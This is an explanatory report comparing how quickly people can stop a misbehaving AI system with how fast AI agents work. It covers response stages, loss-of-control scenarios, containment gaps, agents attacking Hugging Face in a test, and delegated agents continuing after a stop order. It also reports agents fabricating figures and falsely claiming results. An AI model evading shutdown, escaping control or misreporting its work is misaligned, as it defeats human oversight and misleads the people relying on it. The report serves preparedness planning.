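# How fast humans can stop AI systems, compared with how fast AI agents act

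## The question of human response times and AI speed

People have many ways to stop an AI system that acts harmfully and outside its developers' control. These range from ending a program, which an engineer can do within seconds of deciding to, to passing a law, which may take a parliament years. Meanwhile the system keeps working, and some of the damage may be permanent. Whether people can step in soon enough depends on how long the response takes and how long the situation allows. Research on this question is new. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for handling such emergencies, dates most of the directly relevant work to the preceding year.

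### Agents, instances and weights

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it on enormous amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the program. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, that the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy, and can run with suitable hardware.

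An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can run from the same stored weights at once. Ending an instance leaves the weights untouched, so anyone with access to them can start another. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer has no access to most of the copies. Instances of the leading models run mainly in data centers, which are large collections of networked, high-power servers.

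An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Engineers call the connecting software a harness. It links the model to files, accounts and other software, and determines which actions the agent can take, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. An operator can tell an agent to stop or take away its tools, but only taking away the tools is sure to work. Agents can also hand tasks to other agents, an ability that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition of an agent. Stopping one agent therefore may not stop the others it has given tasks to.

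### Loss of control

Loss of control here means a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. In September 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly described a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher also adopts the strict definition, to confine emergency planning to catastrophes.

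The strict definition causes a problem when the question is about timing. Whether people can regain control depends partly on how fast they respond, so defining loss of control by whether they can regain it presupposes the answer. The broader definition avoids this but includes much smaller events. For instance, the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days during a test, but this would probably not qualify under the strict definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, analyses loss of control by degrees, which seems the sensible way to handle the disagreement.

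Experts disagree about how likely the most severe outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The view that monitoring will catch it is partly a claim about response times, so measurements can help test it.

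### Levers

A lever is any means by which people can slow, restrict or stop an AI system. The company that runs the system has the most direct levers, since its staff can end processes, withdraw an agent's passwords and permissions, or take a product offline. Cloud providers and data center operators can shut down a customer's machines. Regulators can order a company to act where the law gives them that power, courts can compel it to obey, and legislatures can change the laws that regulators and courts apply. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many US state statutes let a governor who has declared a disaster suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Grid operators and utilities can cut a site's electricity, network operators can cut its traffic, and armed forces can seize or destroy the site.

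*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. If the firms involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go through the courts.

Methods of stopping AI systems also differ in how much deliberation they need. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which engineers install beforehand and which trip automatically, from escalating measures that someone must authorise one by one. Circuit breakers suit accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, while escalating measures suit a system that works against the response. The most extreme measure is shutting down critical power and production, which itself causes catastrophic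 damage. People who must accept such damage will presumably take longer to decide than an engineer ending a test.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control could fail, lists the conditions for stopping an AI system: people must be able to observe the activity and identify its source, someone must have effective authority, and it must be possible to interrupt the relevant parts while essential functions continue. If nobody has prepared for a condition in advance, meeting it takes time during the emergency. One well-known gap is the lack of clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, reported in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND.

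### Two durations and one comparison

The response time of a lever, R, runs from the first observable sign of a problem until the countermeasure has taken effect. It includes several stages, and the action itself is only the last. The critical window, W, runs from the same first sign until nobody can reverse the harm any longer. In a given scenario, a lever is in time if R < W, and the margin is W − R.

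Whether a company can stop an AI agent in time depends on both its response time and the critical window, which is the time left before the harm can't be undone. A company might need two days to stop one of its agents, counted from the first warning on an engineer's screen to the moment the agent loses its access. If the agent has been corrupting customer records, and the company will keep clean backups for 30 days after the warning, the critical window is 30 days and the response leaves 28 of them to spare. If the agent is instead sending money to the wrong accounts, and the bank can recall the payments only until it settles them two hours after the warning, the same response comes 46 hours too late.

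If the company then improves its procedures and cuts its response time to five hours, almost ten times faster than before, the money is still lost, and the records are safe, as they already were. A faster response changes the outcome only if it brings the response time within the window, so a claim that an authority has "halved its response time" is hard to evaluate without a specific scenario. A short window can still leave enough time to act, since an automatic block that stops the payments two seconds after the warning uses almost none of the two hours.

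The two-hour window in the example comes from the bank's settlement rule, so it would be just as short if a slow clerk had made the payments. An agent's speed determines how much happens within the window and, where harm builds up step by step, also makes the window close sooner.

The inequality simplifies real cases. Harm often occurs in stages, so a response too late to prevent the first stage may still prevent later ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore distinguishes interventions that prevent a catastrophe from those that limit one already under way. R and W are also ranges. The fastest recorded use of a lever shows what is possible under good conditions, while the typical use, which can be much slower, shows what planners can expect.

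Measured response time also depends on when the response is considered complete. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military uses, describes a hypothetical logistics system in which an operator suspends an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through another service until the deadline for safe cancellation has passed. The response was quick if timed only to the confirmation, but it did not stop the changes before the deadline. The article defines control by whether accountable people can intervene "within the time the mission requires", which is equivalent to the critical window. The intervention's effect must also last. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which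 applies a safety engineering method to AI, lists control actions that stop too soon as well as those that come too late.

### A ladder of timescales

The durations range from thousandths of a second to years. An everyday event for each timescale makes the differences easier to remember. The figures are approximate.

| Rung | Familiar event | Clock starts | Clock stops | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
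| Milliseconds | One wingbeat of a honeybee (4 ms) | Wings at the top of the stroke | Wings back at the top | 0.004 |
| Seconds | An emergency stop in a car at 30 mph (3 s) | A hazard appears | The car stands still | 3 |
| Minutes | Boiling a kettle (3 min) | Someone presses the switch | The water boils | 180 |
| Hours | A flight from London to New York (8 h) | Take-off | Landing | 29,000 |
| Days | A letter within one country (2 days) | Posting | Delivery | 170,000 |
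| Weeks | Hatching a hen's egg (3 weeks) | The hen begins to sit | The chick breaks out | 1.8 million |
| Months | A human pregnancy (9 months) | Conception | Birth | 23 million |
| Years | A US presidential term (4 years) | Inauguration | The next inauguration | 126 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 30 billion, so knowing which row a response falls in is often enough to tell whether it can work in time. A response that takes weeks cannot help in a scenario that lasts an hour, whether it takes three weeks or five. Precise timing matters when the response time and the time available fall in the same row or neighbouring ones.

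Eurasia Review reports that on 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents, and within an hour had ended the runs and isolated the machines. That time is measured from when the institute noticed the transfers, so it leaves out any earlier time when a sign was observable but unnoticed. Many published response times have the same defect.

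### Speed of action and pace of progress

"AI speed" has two common meanings, and people regularly switch between them when arguing about it. The first is how fast a deployed system acts, such as how quickly an agent finishes a task, moves money or starts another copy. The second is how fast AI capabilities improve from one model to the next. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki entry from a research group on the future of AI, lists them as separate versions of the argument that events could move too fast for humans to control. It illustrates the general idea with a car, which travels part of its stopping distance before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not be enough.

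The best-known statistic in the field, the "time horizon," can be mistaken for a measure of how long an AI agent works. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model it measures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which an agent should succeed half the time. For an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, the figure was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is not necessarily how long the agent works. METR says that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The growth of time horizons from model to model is evidence about the pace of progress, but measuring how fast an agent acts requires timing the agent itself.

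The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, fears that if AI capabilities improve quickly, little time will separate the first serious warnings from highly capable systems, and research and policy will not have absorbed the warnings by then. His concern is how fast institutions learn over years and generations of models, while this section is about speed of action when someone has to stop a particular system that is already running and doing harm. The pace of AI progress still matters here because it makes measurements outdated. A figure for how fast agents work holds for the models tested and the date of the test, and later models may well be faster.

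The next section divides a response into stages. The report then gives measurements of machine speed, first for a single agent, then for many agents that work in parallel, copy themselves and coordinate, and then for automated trading and computer worms, where software outpaced people long before AI agents existed. The break-in of July 2026 is a case with timings for both sides. The report then covers the levers held by companies, regulators and courts, legislatures, electricity and network operators, and armed forces. The time these levers take informs the discussion of the argument that human levers are too slow, of ways to shorten a response, and of the consequences of false alarms. The last section covers which levers are too slow for which scenarios.

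## The stages of a response, from first signal to effect

Suppose a company uses several AI agents to handle customer records, and at midnight one of them starts copying the records to an outside server. A log records the first transfer, but nobody reads it until an engineer arrives in the morning. She works out which agent is responsible, her manager decides to cut it off, and she cancels its password. The agent is still logged in, so it keeps copying until its session expires at noon. The response takes 12 hours and has five stages.

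| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The log records the first transfer (00:00) | The engineer notices it (09:00) | 9 h |
| Attribution | She notices the transfer (09:00) | She traces it to one agent (11:00) | 2 h |
| Decision | She identifies the agent (11:00) | The manager decides to cut it off (11:30) | 30 min |
| Execution | The manager decides (11:30) | The engineer cancels the password (11:35) | 5 min |
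| Taking effect | She cancels the password (11:35) | The session expires and the copying ends (12:00) | 25 min |

Attribution means finding out what is causing the problem and who is responsible for it. The response time is the sum of the stages:

R = detection + attribution + decision + execution + taking effect

The last two stages make up the execution latency, which is 30 minutes here. The company could truthfully say it can cut off an agent within 30 minutes of deciding to, even though this agent copied records for 12 hours.

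The formula is exact when each stage begins as the previous one ends, but stages can overlap. The manager could have decided at 09:30 to suspend all the company's agents while the engineer was still looking for the agent responsible. With the same execution latency, the copying would have ended at 10:00, making the response time 10 hours even though the stages still add up to 12 hours. However, the company's other agents would have stopped working too.

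The slowest stage largely determines how long a response takes. If the company eliminated the execution latency, the response would still take eleven and a half hours, whereas halving the detection time would save four and a half hours. With five stages, a response takes between one and five times as long as the slowest stage it has to wait for. Neighbouring rows in the ladder of timescales differ by more than a factor of five, so knowing only the slowest stage is enough to place the response to within about one row. An automatic trigger removes the wait for a human decision, but it can't act until something measures the condition that sets it off.

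### Stopping a fault and repairing the damage

Undoing harm that has already happened can take much longer than preventing further harm, as it did after a faulty software update in July 2024. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, which watches business computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the update at 05:27, and machines that came online after that were safe.

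The stop took 78 minutes, counted from the release. The response time was a little shorter when measured from the first observable sign, which was a crash. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, report Microsoft's estimate that the fault hit 8.5 million devices, which is an average of about 109,000 for every minute the update was available. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates to successive groups of machines, so that it can detect a fault before every machine receives it.

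Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that were already crashing. Some of them couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered their owners a workaround. Applying it often meant going to each computer in person. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the company's first automated repair techniques to 22 July, three days after the release. More than 97% of Windows machines running Falcon were online by the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99% were online by the afternoon of 29 July, almost eleven days after the release. That is about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw the update.

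These percentages cover all Windows machines running Falcon, including those that never crashed, and the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 99% figure therefore means that the total was roughly back to normal, though some of the crashed machines may still have been waiting for repair.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, independently measured the disruption by repeatedly checking from outside whether US hospitals' internet services were responding. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals immediately after the update. In their scans of network addresses, they timed an outage from when the number of responding addresses fell well below normal until it recovered. By that measure, 58.1% recovered within six hours, while 7.8% were out for more than 48. The paper calls these shares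 of services, but the counts behind them (321 and 43) match a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the address scans flagged. A responding service doesn't prove that every computer on the wards was working again.

Recovery times differed just as widely among airlines. *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, while United and American recovered sooner. CrowdStrike's stop was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the airlines' own systems and repairs. Microsoft later built a tool for the repair stage. *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* (Microsoft) explains that a computer that repeatedly fails to start can now connect to Microsoft's servers, look for a fix and apply it automatically, if the fault is known and widespread.

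The same distinction applies to AI agents. Ending an agent's processes stops it, but if it has changed passwords or altered records, somebody still has to find and reverse the changes. The critical window may be the time available to stop the agent or the time available to repair the damage. Stopping the agent is enough if the danger is that it will send more money to the wrong accounts. But if a hospital's patients can wait at most six hours for their records, the records have to be restored within that time.

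CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes under favourable conditions. The company had caused the fault, controlled the channel that spread it, and needed nobody's permission to withdraw the update. Nothing was working against its engineers. People facing an attack by unknown AI agents might have none of these advantages.

### Why attribution can block a decision

RAND has tested how officials might handle such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour simulation of a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where the heads of US departments and agencies agree on advice to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and the participants played the principals. Of the 50 participants,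 17 were current or former government officials, and RAND classed seven of those officials as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first turn, the participants learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through digital systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories.

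The participants' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and favoured moving forcefully to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the US would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further. They considered these responses mutually exclusive, because the US could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

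Working out who or what is responsible can delay a decision even when everyone agrees that the situation is urgent. Acting on a wrong guess could rule out the right response later, since a government that has just threatened China will struggle to get its help. Responders may need a diagnosis even when they are certain that an AI system is responsible. Gruetzemacher argues that accidents call for different measures from systems that work against the response.

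But the participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action. They also looked for "no-regret" options, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. Like suspending all the agents in the company example, these steps don't require attribution first.

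Even a quick decision would have been hard to carry out. In all four runs, participants questioned whether the US could shut down the systems at risk on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely, and they expected to need the cooperation of the companies that make and run them. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks the government would need to coordinate the shutdown.

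The exercise is good evidence of what holds up a decision, but not of how long the delay would be. RAND's designers chose the one-week gap between turns and wrote a scenario in which attribution was difficult. Officials with real intelligence reports might reach a conclusion sooner or never reach one.

Later exercises in Europe ran into a similar problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time deciding whether the attacks amounted to one when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the model's developer, a company their own government had publicly backed,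 for information about the model's risks.

### Detection, escalation and containment

In their July 2025 RAND study of emergency preparedness, which covers every stage of a response, Somani and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or on what the best warning signs would be. Detection currently depends on developers testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, and independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. There may be nobody monitoring a given copy of an open-weight model, so the first observable sign may come from a victim.

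Escalation means passing a warning on to people with the authority to act, and it comes between detection and decision. Somani and colleagues find that developers' published safety frameworks lack thresholds for an emergency response and don't share a consistent approach to escalating risks. They recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. Practice probably matters as much as the protocols. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, lists late detection and "Response capacity exists on paper only" among the main points of the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on serious AI incidents.

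Somani and colleagues conclude that ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Late detection adds its own hours to the total response time and can also lengthen every later stage, because responders have more copies to find and more machines to isolate if the system has been spreading in the meantime. The formula still holds, but planners can't calculate the benefit of faster detection by changing only the first term.

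### Problems with recorded response times

Real durations for the formula come mostly from incidents that somebody chose to publish. A company that stopped an agent within an hour has more reason to write about it than one that took three weeks. Incidents too large to hide, such as the CrowdStrike outage, are an exception. Incidents that nobody noticed have the longest response times, and they are missing entirely. Published cases therefore probably make responses look faster than they are.

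The start of an incident can also be hard to date. CrowdStrike could date its fault to the minute because it had released the update itself. Other investigators often have to work backwards through logs, and each earlier sign they find lengthens the measured response, even though the responders did nothing differently. Hindsight can also make a sign look obvious when it was one odd log entry among thousands. The problem may be worst for loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that it will emerge gradually in most cases, so there may be no single moment when it begins. A careful account gives two response times, one measured from the first sign that investigators later found and one from the moment somebody noticed. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a valuable case because timings are available for both the agents and the people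 responding.

The fastest past response is a poor guide to the next one, and an average isn't much better. If a company resolves nine incidents in an hour each and a tenth in 91 hours, its average is ten hours, which isn't close to any of the actual times. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on the reliability of online services, uses simulations and statistical analysis to show that the mean time to recovery is a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends. The share of responses that fit within the critical window is more useful to a planner. In the hospital data, 58.1% of recoveries were complete within six hours, and about 92% within 48 hours.

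## How fast a single AI agent works

The serial speed-up of an AI agent is the time a skilled person takes to do a task divided by the elapsed time one agent takes. Both times are measured from receiving the task to handing in the result. If a programmer fixes a fault in four hours and an agent fixes it in 30 minutes, the serial speed-up is 8. At that pace, an agent could do 16 hours of a person's work in the two hours before a bank settles a payment.

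An agent's elapsed time has three parts:

elapsed time = text generation + tool use + waiting

An AI agent spends time generating text whenever it reasons, writes code or issues a command. It also spends time running those commands, for example to compile code into a working program, and waiting for things such as a person's approval or a free slot on a busy server. The execution times in *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, include all three. An agent with a fast model can therefore finish later than one with a slow model if it takes more steps or uses slower tools.

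### From tokens to minutes

Language models generate text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58 to 79 tokens per second, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran at 79 to 97, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 83. Eighty tokens per second is roughly 3,600 words a minute.

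Specialised hardware is about ten times faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. In August 2026 only selected customers could use it. Cerebras also runs Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, at 981 tokens per second. VentureBeat (2026) reports that this is 23 times the median speed among providers of the same model, so an agent's speed depends heavily on which provider runs its model. The fastest entry on the October leaderboard was Celeris-1, at 1,663 tokens per second, but it had no capability score there.

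How long a task takes at these speeds depends on how much text the model generates. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, generated an average of 27,000 tokens per task in the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. At 79 tokens per second, that takes about 342 seconds, or just under six minutes. The table shows how long the same amount of text would take at other speeds, from the first token to the last.

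| Model and service | Tokens per second | Time for 27,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 79 | 5 min 42 s |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 83 | 5 min 25 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest setting | 97 | 4 min 38 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 36 s |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 28 s |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 16 s |

Models use different amounts of text for the same work. Claude Fable 5.1 matched GPT-6 Astra's score in the September test but used 78,000 tokens per task. At its October speed of 65 tokens per second, generating that many takes 20 minutes. It generates tokens only slightly more slowly than GPT-6 Astra, so most of the difference in time comes from the amount of text.

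A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, from November 2026, lists the average time each model took per task. The ten highest-scoring models with a listed time took between 10 and 42 minutes. Two lower-scoring models, K2 Horizon 375B and Beam 1.0, had equal scores. In October, K2 Horizon had generated text more than twice as fast as Beam (681 tokens per second against 295), but in the November edition it took about twice as long per task (3.9 minutes against 1.9).

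### What faster generation leaves unchanged

Suppose a share f of an agent's elapsed time goes to generating text, and new hardware makes generation k times faster. If the other parts stay the same and nothing overlaps, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With Ultrafast's best case of k = 14, an agent that spends 90% of its time generating text finishes about six times as fast. An agent that spends 50% of its time generating text finishes 1.9 times as fast, and one that spends 10% finishes only 1.1 times as fast. Even if generation were instant, the 50% agent would finish only twice as fast.

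OpenAI's researchers commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. In a product announcement, OpenAI says it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day instead. That can't be true of every experiment. If an experiment trains a model for eight hours, a faster agent can shorten the planning and analysis but not the training.

Agents can also save time by doing other work while an experiment runs. In trials by METR (2026), agents could run several experiments at once, without waiting for each to finish. They used up their text-generation budget roughly twice as fast as agents in earlier trials, which had a single machine. METR describes this as an informal observation, but it suggests that the earlier agents were idle about half the time.

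People cause long waits too. METR's standard test of a model involves about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice the test takes at least one to two weeks, because runs need restarting, some tasks need repair, and reviewers check suspicious results by hand. A faster chip barely speeds up an agent that has to wait for this kind of review. An agent acting outside its developers' control may not ask for approval, so it could be faster than the same agent doing authorised work.

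Choosing better experiments saves an AI agent time that it couldn't save by generating text faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. Each participant, human or model, proposed experiments one at a time, and the same AI coding agent carried them out on a single chip. The budget was 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experiment time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

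This factor leaves out the time spent thinking and writing code, so it isn't a full serial speed-up. The tasks also had clear scores that took minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the factors for two older models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Generating text faster may still help indirectly. An older model, Claude Opus 5.0, needed less experiment time when it generated more text while planning and interpreting its experiments. Faster hardware would let an agent do more of this planning and interpretation while an experiment runs, without adding to the elapsed time.

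### Measurements against people

The most direct comparison of people and agents on office work is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025). It gave 16 tasks to four agents and 48 freelance professionals, with three professionals assigned to each task. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They included checking attendance data, building a model to predict share prices and designing a company's web page. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands running on different models. The researchers recorded every mouse click and keystroke, and a program checked the results at several points in each task.

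On tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, a serial speed-up of about 8.5 times (1 ÷ 0.117). They also took 96.4% fewer actions, so each action took an agent about three times as long as it took a person. The action figures partly reflect how actions were recorded, since a person types a phrase at a time and an agent can enter a whole file in one action. Even so, the agents were faster because they needed far fewer actions. For instance, they would write a short program where a person would edit a spreadsheet by hand.

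The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the humans'. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other versions. The factor of 8.5 covers only the tasks where no such problem spoiled the result, and these probably suit agents best.

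Adding a person to the process reduced the speed advantage. In one trial, Manus had failed at data analysis because it couldn't navigate the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone, which is about 3.2 times as fast.

The agents in this comparison are now old, and more recent tests often don't include human times. Next.js' *Agent Evals*, which times agents on programming tasks, lists 230 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 276 seconds for Claude Opus 5.5. Calculating a serial speed-up from these figures would require knowing how long a programmer would take on the same tasks.

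METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which is consistent with a factor of 8.5. Its explanation is much the same as the one the recordings suggest, that agents take fewer actions because they often write code in one go and look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the harness and the company running the model. The people it times are new to each task. An employee who already knows the system would usually be faster, so the agent's speed-up would be smaller.

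### Why a longer time horizon doesn't mean a longer run

METR calculates its time horizons from how long human experts take on each task and how often agents succeed at it, so they don't depend on how long the agents take. If an agent with a 16-hour time horizon worked eight times as fast as a person, its successful attempts at a 16-hour task would take two hours.

Failed attempts also take time. If each attempt took the same time and had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent that could tell when it had failed would need two attempts on average, and its speed-up would fall from 8 to 4. Real failures are less random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so trying again helps only with the rest.

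### Longer work and larger budgets

METR's "expenditure horizon" measures how an agent's advantage over a person changes as the work continues. It is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by another 1%. It then had six AI models try to beat a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days.

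The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two older models' apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%. At 16 hours per 1%, a person would need about 24 hours of work, or three working days, for the same gain. If the agent needed the full five days, it was slower than the person, even though it had 32 chips for its experiments. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the gain came from changes worth adopting.

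These results are sensitive to METR's assumptions. If a 1% improvement cost a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. Experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently. Agents look much cheaper on tasks they can finish. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that tasks at a model's 50% time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge. The speedrun has no end point, so an agent keeps spending money on it after running out of easy improvements.

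Newer models seem to keep making progress for longer. In February 2026, *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, found that progress typically levelled off after about nine hours, and that agents then spent much of their effort on retries and repeated experiments. In November, *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with two or four shorter runs using the same total chip time, testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six engineering tasks. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons. In TasteVal, with a budget of 40 hours of chip time, 43% of runs with Claude Fable 5.1 were still improving their result after 30 hours, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

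TasteVal also casts doubt on how long METR's finding will hold. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run, $282 against $9,123. METR expects agents' returns to eventually stop diminishing faster than people's, and expects the expenditure horizon to be meaningless from then on. People who take days to respond can't assume that the agent will have stalled in the meantime.

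### Speed in cyber operations

The best-known figures for an agent's speed in a real attack come from Anthropic's November 2025 account of GTG-1002, its name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

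That rate doesn't give a serial speed-up, because Anthropic didn't publish how long humans would take to do the same work. The rate also probably reflects many instances working at once. At 80 tokens per second, a single instance needs half a second to write even a 40-token command, not counting time spent reasoning. As in the office study, speed didn't guarantee quality. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained information that it hadn't, so the attackers had to check its results.

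An exercise from the UK's AI Security Institute comes closer to a fair comparison. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The institute limits attempts by the number of tokens, and neither that limit nor the number of steps shows how long the agent took. Nobody has shown that the factor of 8.5 from office work applies here, but if it did, an agent would need about two hours and 20 minutes.

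### Earlier forecasts of AI speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, only much faster. His example was a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Today's models can take in a book about as quickly, but their measured speed-ups on whole tasks are closer to 10 than to 10,000, and they can't do everything a person can. Bostrom also expected such a fast mind to prefer digital work, because the physical world would seem to it to move in slow motion.

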